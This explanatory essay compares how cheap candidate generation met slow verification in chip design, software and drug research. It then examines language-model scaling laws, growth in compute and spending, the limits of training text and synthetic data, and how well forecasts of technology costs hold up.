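In chip design, software and drug research, people learned to produce candidates (circuits, programs, molecules) much more cheaply, but testing whether they worked stayed slow and expensive. Chip makers coped with this for decades, but drug companies did not, and the cost of developing each new drug rose for about sixty years.

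### The gap between transistors and designers

In the 1990s the chip industry began to fear that it could manufacture more transistors than its engineers could use. William Spencer, who ran the industry's research consortium SEMATECH, presented a chart of this "design productivity crisis". *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) gives the growth in chip complexity as about 60% a year and the growth in designers' productivity as about 20%. Charles Seitz illustrated the design work with a one-page plot of a patch of chip a quarter of a millimetre wide. At that scale, the whole chip would have filled 6,400 pages.

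At those rates, a design team would have to become 18 times as large in ten years to fill each new chip. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) puts SEMATECH's figures at 40% and 20%, which would require a team only 4.7 times as large. The two versions may describe different kinds of chip. The industry's 1997 roadmap, *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, forecast that memory chips would hold 59% more bits each year, while microprocessors would grow 38% a year, from 11 million transistors in 1997 to 1.4 billion in 2012. A memory chip repeats one small cell many times, so extra bits need little extra design. The lower growth rate is therefore probably the better guide to how fast the designers' work was growing.

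Harry Foster, now chief verification scientist at Siemens, which sells chip-design software, observes that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. Better tools are a large part of the reason. Engineers increasingly wrote a description of what a circuit should do, and software turned it into logic gates, placed them on the chip and wired them together. The 2001 edition of the roadmap, by then called the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), estimated that designing a chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million and would have cost $342 million without the tools and methods introduced since 1993. These figures come from a cost model, not company accounts. If they are roughly right, the tools alone raised productivity by 48% a year, more than twice the rate on SEMATECH's chart.

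The tools helped much less with verification, which means checking that a design does what its designers intended. By 2001 verification had become the largest cost of designing a chip. The most complex projects had two or three engineers checking the design for every one creating it. The ITRS attributed this partly to the success of the other tools, which had sped up everything except verification. It warned that verification would stop the industry's progress without major breakthroughs.

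### Why nobody can check every state

The state of a digital circuit is the pattern of ones and zeros in its memory elements. A circuit with 300 one-bit elements, far fewer than in a real processor, has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If a billion computers had each checked a billion states a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them.

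Growth makes this worse very quickly. Doubling the transistors on a chip usually doubles the number of memory elements as well, from $n$ to $2n$, and the number of possible states goes from $2^n$ to

$$2^{2n} = (2^n)^2$$

So each doubling under Moore's law can square the number of states.

The number of possible states exaggerates the practical difficulty, because a circuit never enters many of them and a single mistake usually shows up in many of the states it does enter. Engineers simulate only a tiny fraction of a chip's possible behaviour, but the ITRS noted that simulation catches far more errors than this fraction suggests. The errors it misses mostly occur only under a rare combination of circumstances.

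In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, traced errors in his results to the division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor. The circuit used a lookup table to work out each quotient, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Intel estimated that about one random division in 9 billion would come out wrong, so a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of meeting the error. A simulation running a thousand divisions a second would take ten months to do them all, whereas a finished Pentium could do them in an afternoon.

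Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. If the mistake had been in software, users would only have needed to install an update.

### How engineers made checking easier

Engineers can reuse a block they have already checked, which saves design time and can save even more checking time. Suppose a chip consists of two blocks with 20 memory elements each. Together they have $2^{40}$ possible states, about a trillion. If engineers can check each block separately, they need to cover only $2 \times 2^{20}$ states, about two million. The saving depends on specifying exactly what each block needs from its neighbours. If one block works only if data stays the same while it waits, and the other sometimes changes that data, both can pass their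 own tests and the chip will still fail.

Chip designers have since extended reuse from blocks to programs that generate whole families of circuits. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a group that produced eleven processor designs in five years this way. But checking one circuit in a family does not automatically verify the others.

Hardware emulation runs several orders of magnitude faster than simulation in software. Engineers load the design into a machine built from reprogrammable chips, which then behaves like the new chip, though more slowly. This lets programmers start testing their code before the chip exists. But an emulator still tries one case after another, and each one-bit memory element added to a design doubles the number of possible states. A thousandfold speedup therefore makes up for only about ten more memory elements, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand.

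Formal proof can show that a circuit is correct without testing every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. But it adds them column by column, as on paper, and every column follows the same rule. Each column receives two binary digits and a carry, so it has only eight possible inputs. If every column handles all eight correctly and passes its carry to the next, the whole sum must be right. Proof tools find similar arguments for much less regular circuits. By 2001 processor makers were using these tools on particularly difficult parts of chips whose high sales justified the expert labour.

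Proof tools were also unpredictable. The ITRS reported that no known method could verify some designs with fewer than a hundred memory elements, while some with thousands were easy to verify. A proof establishes only that the circuit meets its specification, so a circuit can pass and still be wrong if the engineers forgot to write down a requirement.

Engineers can also restrict themselves to designs they know how to check. They had already done this to find manufacturing flaws. Almost all chips link their memory elements into chains, so that a test machine can set the chip to a chosen state and read out what it does next. The chains take up space, but without them much of the testing would be intractable. The ITRS called for the same approach to design errors, even though it would make some chips slower. One early project added a small, simple processor to check a large one's results as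 it ran.

### What the surveys of chip projects show

The ITRS thought that without such restrictions, verification was unlikely to be feasible for the designs expected after 2007. Since that year, Siemens and the survey firm Wilson Research Group have surveyed chip engineers on how their projects turn out. Their best-known measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip can go into production without a corrected version. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, from Siemens's training site Verification Academy, gives a rate of 30 to 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip in 2018.

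About two-thirds of projects needed a second version of the chip even in the good years. The first chip was in effect the last and fastest test. Chips became far more complex during that decade, but the share needing a second version hardly changed. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) takes this as a sign that verification was improving about as fast as designs grew.

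Then the rate fell:

| Survey | First-silicon success | How the survey found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 30–33% (26% in 2018) | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | a commercial sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | a commercial sample provider |

The change in the last column makes the fall between 2022 and 2024 hard to interpret. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the change as measuring the same population. The description of the change is slightly uncertain, since Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) said that the 2024 participants came from industry lists too. But the rate also fell between 2020 and 2022, under the old method, and between 2024 and 2026, under the new one. The latest survey included 320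 chip engineers, so the sampling error on a result of 5% would be only two or three points.

Even a real decline in the survey results could come from a change in who answered. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right. Wang adds that Siemens sells verification tools and that engineers reported the figures themselves. A project can also miss first-silicon success because its managers chose to manufacture early and fix the remaining bugs later.

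Foster thinks the fall has more than one cause. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he points out that chips now contain many processors, run a lot of their own software and must meet safety and security requirements. Even if every block is correct and every proof passes, the product can still fail when software, power management and a heavy workload interact in a way that nobody specified. The older remedies work best on parts with a clear specification, so they help less with these failures.

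Verification takes roughly half of project time in the 2026 survey, so even a tool that designed chips instantly would at most double the pace of a project. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) finds that 82.8% of participants already use AI for verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% use it throughout. These tools have not yet visibly raised the success rate, but the survey cannot show what the rate would have been without them.

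AI may also create more to check. *Design Conductor* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a processor able to run Linux, and argues that such agents must cover the entire process or the remaining steps will limit them. Wang describes how checking could become such a limit if an agent proposes more variants than the simulators and engineers can examine. Good variants then wait in the queue, and engineers accept fewer changes even though the agent proposes more.

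### Brooks on testing and on tenfold gains in software

Programmers met the same problem earlier. Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360, one of the largest software projects of the 1960s. His rule in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) was to schedule a third of a project's time for planning, a sixth for writing the code and half for testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. On this schedule, a machine that wrote the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

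Brooks made the argument more general in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in deciding exactly what a program should do, in all its interlocking detail, and in testing that design. The accidental ones come from the tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow computers. He predicted that no single advance would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. Removing all the accidental difficulties would give a tenfold gain only if they took up at least nine-tenths of the work, and he thought earlier tools had already removed the worst of them.

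Brooks didn't think proof would solve the problem either, because a proof needs a specification, and writing a complete and consistent one is the hardest part of the job. He also wrote that software progress looked slow because people compared it with computer hardware, whose rapid progress was the exception in the history of technology.

Several computer scientists replied to Brooks. Brad Cox, in *There Is a Silver Bullet* (1990), expected a large gain from a market in ready-made software components, which would let programmers assemble most of a program instead of writing it. David Harel, in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992), imagined the same pessimistic essay appearing in 1952. He argued that perhaps no single invention of the following decades would have refuted it, but together they had transformed programming. Brooks reviewed the replies in 1995 and stood by his prediction.

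Brooks's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns one advance and one decade, so it is compatible with the very large gain Harel described, which came from many advances over a longer time. Cox was right that reuse would matter. A programmer today can build a web shop mostly from existing components, many of them free, and thousands of other users have already found many of their faults. Reuse saves work because programmers share the checking as well as the writing.

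Programmers also found that they could do part of the checking after release. A company that runs a website can give a new version to one user in a hundred, watch for errors and withdraw it within minutes. This works when mistakes do little harm and can be undone. Engineers who write software for aircraft or pacemakers cannot check this way, and they still spend heavily on checking before release.

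### Cheaper candidates and dearer drugs

Drug research became far better at producing candidates, and some of the gains were as large as those in computing. Jack Scannell and colleagues listed several in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012). With new methods, a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules in a year. DNA sequencing was more than a billion times as fast as in the 1970s. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

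Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling to about an eightieth of its original level by 2010. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" gives four explanations. A new drug has to improve on all the good existing drugs, many of which have become cheap. Regulators grew more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies added staff and spent freely while profits were high. The industry also relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, though success in that test is weak evidence that a drug will help a patient.

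Scannell and Jim Bosley took up the last explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Before trying a drug on people, a company tests it on stand-ins such as isolated proteins, cells and mice. The predictive validity of a stand-in is the correlation $\rho$ between drugs' results in that test and their value in patients. A test with $\rho = 1$ ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with $\rho = 0$ is no better than choosing at random.

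A simplified version of their model shows how validity and quantity compare. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution, a company tests $n$ of them, and it develops the one with the highest score. The expected value of the chosen drug, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

$$\rho \times m(n)$$

where $m(n)$ is the expected highest result among $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.38 for a hundred thousand. The highest score rises very slowly as $n$ grows, but validity multiplies the whole result:

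| Predictive validity | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |

If a company tests ten times as many molecules but validity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, it ends up with a slightly worse drug, at 1.54 instead of 1.62. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 cancels nearly all the gain from testing a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, which also includes a minimum standard that a drug must reach, gives the same general result. They note that many people in the industry would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to measure it.

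Validity may also have fallen because researchers find good drugs for diseases whose tests predict results in patients well, and those diseases then need less research. An infection that behaves in mice much as it does in people is an example. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's, disproportionately lack a good test. Scannell and Bosley can't prove that lower validity caused the decline, because nobody recorded the predictive validity of old tests, but their model shows that a modest fall would have been enough.

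The decline appears to have stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had risen modestly since then. They gave much of the credit to better information, including genetic evidence that a particular protein contributes to a disease, which is an improvement in validity. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases and cancers, for which trials can be smaller and regulators more flexible.

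The main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Approvals vary widely from year to year, with 37 in 2022 and 55 in 2023. A drug for a few thousand patients also counts as much as one for millions, so the recovery is less impressive for health than the count suggests, and it is nowhere near reversing an eightyfold fall.

### Why checking improved more for chips than for drugs

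Chip engineers could make their designs easier to check by dividing a processor into blocks, keeping the connections simple and leaving out features that nobody knew how to verify. Drug researchers can't redesign the human body. A simulated logic gate also behaves almost exactly like a real one, whereas results in mice are only a rough guide to how a drug will affect people. More computing power could therefore improve the checks on chips, but in drug research it mostly produced more candidates to put through the same weak tests.

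How soon developers learn whether a product works also matters. A chip maker finds out within months whether a design works and can trace the fault if it doesn't. A drug company may wait ten years for a trial result and still not know why the drug failed, so it learns much less about how to improve its earlier tests. No test accurately shows whether a program is what its users wanted, but programmers can find out from the users in days.

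For language models, this history suggests that cheaper output will be most useful where people can test it quickly and accurately, or can rearrange the work so that they can. It also casts doubt on plans to produce thousands of answers and keep the best, unless the method of choosing is good, because the same arithmetic applies as in drug screening. But checking won't necessarily stay slow, because a language model can at least try to judge candidates, which none of the older tools for producing them could do. Its judgement may not be valid enough to help, and better writing or programming ability would not show that it is.

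## Pretraining language models: buying compute and running short of text

Developers can buy more compute for pretraining, but they also need text, which people have to write. Since 2020 developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs by a factor of thousands, mostly by spending more. The supply of new text grows far more slowly. How much this shortage matters depends on how far compute and text can substitute for each other, which researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind measured in 2022.

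### How the 2022 law divides the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor on the loss. The size term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from limited text. Because the terms add up, making the model larger does nothing to reduce the data term.

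Hoffmann and colleagues reported $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that these constants fit them badly. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse, because it raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

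Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget when the loss formula's exponents for model size and data are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, the ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. If compute rises a hundredfold, both the model and its text should therefore grow tenfold. Under the 2020 law, most of any new compute should go into a larger model.

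Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the new advice against the company's model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Suppose a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and keeps enlarging the model. The corrected law gives these losses:

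| Parameters | Loss on 1.4 trillion tokens | Gain from the tenfold increase | Loss with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.250 | | 2.151 |
| 10 billion | 2.053 | 0.197 | 2.039 |
| 100 billion | 1.964 | 0.088 | 1.964 |
| 1 trillion | 1.925 | 0.040 | 1.915 |
| 10 trillion | 1.907 | 0.018 | 1.882 |

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss less than half as much as the previous one. The data term stays at 0.075, so no model trained on this text once can reach a loss below 1.892. With the compute for the 10-trillion-parameter model, the developer could instead train a model of about 840 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.882.

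Developers often depart from this balance on purpose. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens does only slightly worse than the balanced model for the same training compute, which has 26 billion parameters and takes 2.6 times as much compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes, so running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Developers who expect heavy use therefore "overtrain" small models, training them on much more than 20 tokens per parameter.

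The law is much less reliable for long-range forecasts than for choosing this balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit.

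If compute grows fivefold a year, a 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement about compute equals 1.6 to 3.1 years of growth. The disagreement about loss is small because the curve is flat. In the last two rows of the table, ten times the compute lowers the balanced loss by only 0.033. OpenAI could therefore predict GPT-4's loss accurately, while a similar formula might still give a badly wrong estimate of the compute needed for a particular improvement.

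### Where the growth in compute came from

Training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, according to Epoch AI. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips and ran them for 1.53 times as long, and the chips became 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in these models' compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

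Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, gives a faster pace for frontier language models. Since 2020, their training compute has grown fivefold a year and their training cost 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.43 times as much training compute each year as the year before. Compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold in total, with cheaper computation contributing a factor of about 8 and extra spending a factor of about 1,300.

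Under Moore's law, someone who spent the same amount on a new computer every few years got a much better one each time. An AI developer whose budget had stayed at its 2020 level would also have been able to double its compute about every two years, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the actual growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Chip makers had to spend more on each generation of factories, but they could spread that cost over a growing number of customers, and for decades the price per transistor fell.

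Longer runs will probably stop contributing soon. A developer largely settles on algorithms and chips when a run begins, so a longer run relies on older ones. Suppose the run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts $T$ years, while algorithms and chips together improve at a rate $g$. The effective compute is then proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

which is greatest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. This makes $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. At their recent rate of growth, runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers will then have to add chips even faster if they want to keep up the old pace.

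### How long spending can keep growing

Larger purchases of computing power take longer to deliver. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a developer could rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre would take one to two years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time before investors find out whether the money was well spent.

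OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion, and at its recent growth rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the delays to push this back to around 2035. It assumed that investors will want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and that nobody can speed up construction much, although xAI built a data centre with over 100,000 chips in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delays might grow only half as fast as it thought.

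Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating when training systems would become too expensive to fund. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A site planned for 2026 would have more than 400,000 much faster chips, making the system about 160 times as powerful, which is 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought that spending $140 billion was barely plausible and that spending $770 billion was not plausible unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

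Once funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. By Nesov's figures, training compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

Readers questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One expected progress in AI to slow only two or three years after compute does, since developers need time to make full use of the compute they have. The same reader thought most of Nvidia's profit margin would disappear, making data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov calculated that even a 60% saving would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years, because the saving can happen only once. Another reader thought factories would keep producing more chips even if investment slowed, and put long-run growth at 1.56-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take about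 17 years instead of 22.

Spending has since sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The company's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the commercial success that Nesov's forecast depends on looks more likely than when he wrote.

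OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would grow to 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To make world supply quadruple each year, investors would have to more than double their spending annually, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Three doublings would take it to nearly 8% of today's output.

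Manufacturing capacity also limits the world's supply of AI chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the chip maker TSMC raised its investment too late and will not meet demand for at least two years. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and is on course for 86% in 2027. Much of the increase is capacity given up by makers of smartphone chips, who need less because phone sales are weak. Once AI takes nearly all of the output, TSMC can produce more AI chips only by adding capacity.

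A manager at the chip designer Broadcom told reporters that lasers and circuit boards were also in short supply (Jacobs, *Broadcom sounds the alarm*). *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) lists further obstacles, including power and the grid, slow construction, immature technology and difficulty raising money. In the November 2026 estimates, the total computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long if the chip supply grows at that rate.

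Even if spending stayed flat, compute would keep growing, because companies would add chips to those they already have and each new generation would be better than the last. Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly, but it doesn't think the recent pace can last unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

### How much text there is

The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of public text that people have written. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion web pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures imply a stock of about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

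Villalobos and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10 to 40% of this text without losing much performance. Developers can also use the same text several times, which they counted as a three- to fivefold increase in the supply. Keeping a fifth of the text and using it four times gives the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, not far below the raw total.

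The largest published training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that training sets would match the usable stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers overtrained their largest models fivefold, this would happen about a year sooner.

Even large errors in the estimated stock of text would change these dates little. If the stock were twice as large, developers growing their training sets 2.4-fold a year would use up the difference in under ten months. Private messages and closed social media could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would also help little. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words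 a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The published sizes of training sets have matched the forecast so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, according to Nesov, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported using 36 trillion and 40 trillion, about 2.5 times as many as Llama 3. Developers of the most powerful models tend to keep these figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to using all the available text.

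A change in model design may have brought the shortage closer. Many recent models are sparse, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. Sparse models reach a given loss with less compute, but they need more text to make the best use of that compute. Nesov cites measurements from 2025 in which a model that used an eighth of its parameters at a time needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that used a thirty-second needed six times as many. For ordinary models, he assumes 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta measured for Llama 3, instead of 20. On these assumptions, the sparsest model would need 400 trillion tokens for a training run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which developers could afford in 2026. Villalobos and colleagues had expected training runs to need that much text only at about 12 times the compute.

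When text runs out, progress should slow gradually. Suppose an ordinary model uses the equivalent of 400 trillion fresh tokens in the balanced proportion, and compute then grows tenfold at a time with no more text. According to the corrected 2022 law, the first tenfold increase removes 30% of the loss above the floor, compared with 34% if text had grown too. The second removes 19% and the third 11%. These figures are far outside the range of the original experiments, so only the general pattern deserves much trust. At recent growth rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months, so it could be two or three years before a shortage of text made a large difference to the loss.

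### Repeated and synthetic text

Most of what researchers know about repeating text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained models on the same text several times and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. Nesov reads their results as showing that going through the text about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much, and that going through it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. Villalobos and colleagues report that repeating text and adding computer code could together make up for losing up to three-quarters of the text.

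These experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens, and a reader of Nesov's post doubted that the result would carry over to datasets many times larger. A very large dataset already contains twenty different explanations of the same equation, so a model may gain little from seeing them all again. Nesov replied that developers could repeat their best text more often than the rest. In one of the 2023 experiments, a model trained twice on the better half of a dataset outperformed one trained once on the whole dataset.

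Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any training set published by mid-2025. But models trained on their own output over successive generations tend to lose the rarer features of human writing, and their text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text reduced the damage.

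Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from computer-generated examples. Checking adds information that the model did not supply. If a model writes a thousand proofs and a program discards the wrong ones, the rest are a better guide to correct reasoning than the unfiltered output. No program can check an essay or a piece of advice this way, and in 2024 it was still unclear whether synthetic data would help much with ordinary language.

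Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, but thought these would not prevent a shortage if training datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year. They had more hope for synthetic data, scientific records such as genomes, and algorithms that learn more from each token. They concluded that developers would probably find a way around the shortage, but they could not calculate this as they had calculated the shortage itself.

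### GPT-4.5 and the shift away from pretraining alone

Developers had begun to change their approach well before the text ran out. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Nesov estimates that training it took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 15 times as many as GPT-4. For ordinary models with size and training data in balance, the corrected 2022 law predicts a loss of 1.90 with GPT-4's compute and 1.87 with GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's researchers said that GPT-4.5 had improved as their scaling laws predicted, but they did not publish the losses.

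GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on most tests. But it scored far below o3-mini, a much cheaper model that reasons at length before answering, in competition mathematics. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API in July 2025, less than five months after its release, and recommended a cheaper model instead. The scaling law had apparently held, but the improvement was not worth the price when other uses of compute gave larger gains.

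Those other uses were mainly reinforcement learning, often on tasks with checkable answers, and longer computation when answering. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. The gap probably understates what pretraining can contribute, because developers now put their best work into reasoning models. Every reasoning model is also pretrained first, so its score includes whatever pretraining contributed.

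Text is no less important after the shift. A model that reasons at length generates many more tokens for each answer, so developers have a stronger reason to keep it small and overtrain it, and overtraining uses more text. Nesov also suspected in 2025 that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning models too.

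The stock of human writing grows by at most 10% a year, however much developers spend. Heat-assisted recording allowed the density of hard disks to keep rising, but no technique has done the same for the stock of human writing. Developers can instead get more out of each token and train on data other than human writing, much as chip makers turned to extra cores when clock speeds stalled.

Like extra cores, checked synthetic data and reinforcement learning help with some tasks much more than others. They can replace new text in mathematics and programming, where a computer can produce as many problems as a developer wants to pay for. They help much less with facts that few people have written down, or with judgement that no program can score. Progress in those areas depends mostly on learning more from existing text. People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the words used to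 train a language model, so learning from far less data is possible in principle, but that doesn't show when researchers will achieve it in a machine.

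## Prices and capabilities of language models compared with other technologies over time

Forecasters extrapolate the prices and test scores of language models much as earlier forecasters extrapolated trends in transistors and disks. Nagy and colleagues tested how well this method works for other technologies. For each past year in their records, they fitted several laws to the costs known by then and compared the resulting forecasts with later costs. Some laws related cost to the date, others to yearly or cumulative production. Most did about equally well, and the differences between technologies were roughly ten times as large as the differences between laws. One law, which combined the date with cumulative production, fitted past costs well but made such erratic forecasts that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

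Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a simple extrapolation should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a usual amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Nothing reverses a shock the following year, so shocks accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate $\mu$ from past data, and a small error in it grows with every year ahead. For a forecast $t$ years ahead from $m$ years of data, the variance of the error is

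$$K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The $t$ comes from future shocks and the $t^2/m$ from the error in the estimated trend. Ten years ahead with 5 years of data, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30. With 40 years of data it is 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. More data reduces only the error in the trend, so even a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly would be left with 10.

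Transistor prices fell by 39% a year over the 38 years of data, and the standard deviation of yearly changes in log price, $K$, was 0.24. Ten years at that rate makes a transistor about 150 times cheaper. A ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3.7 in either direction when it is based on 5 years of data, and by a factor of 2.3 when it is based on 40.

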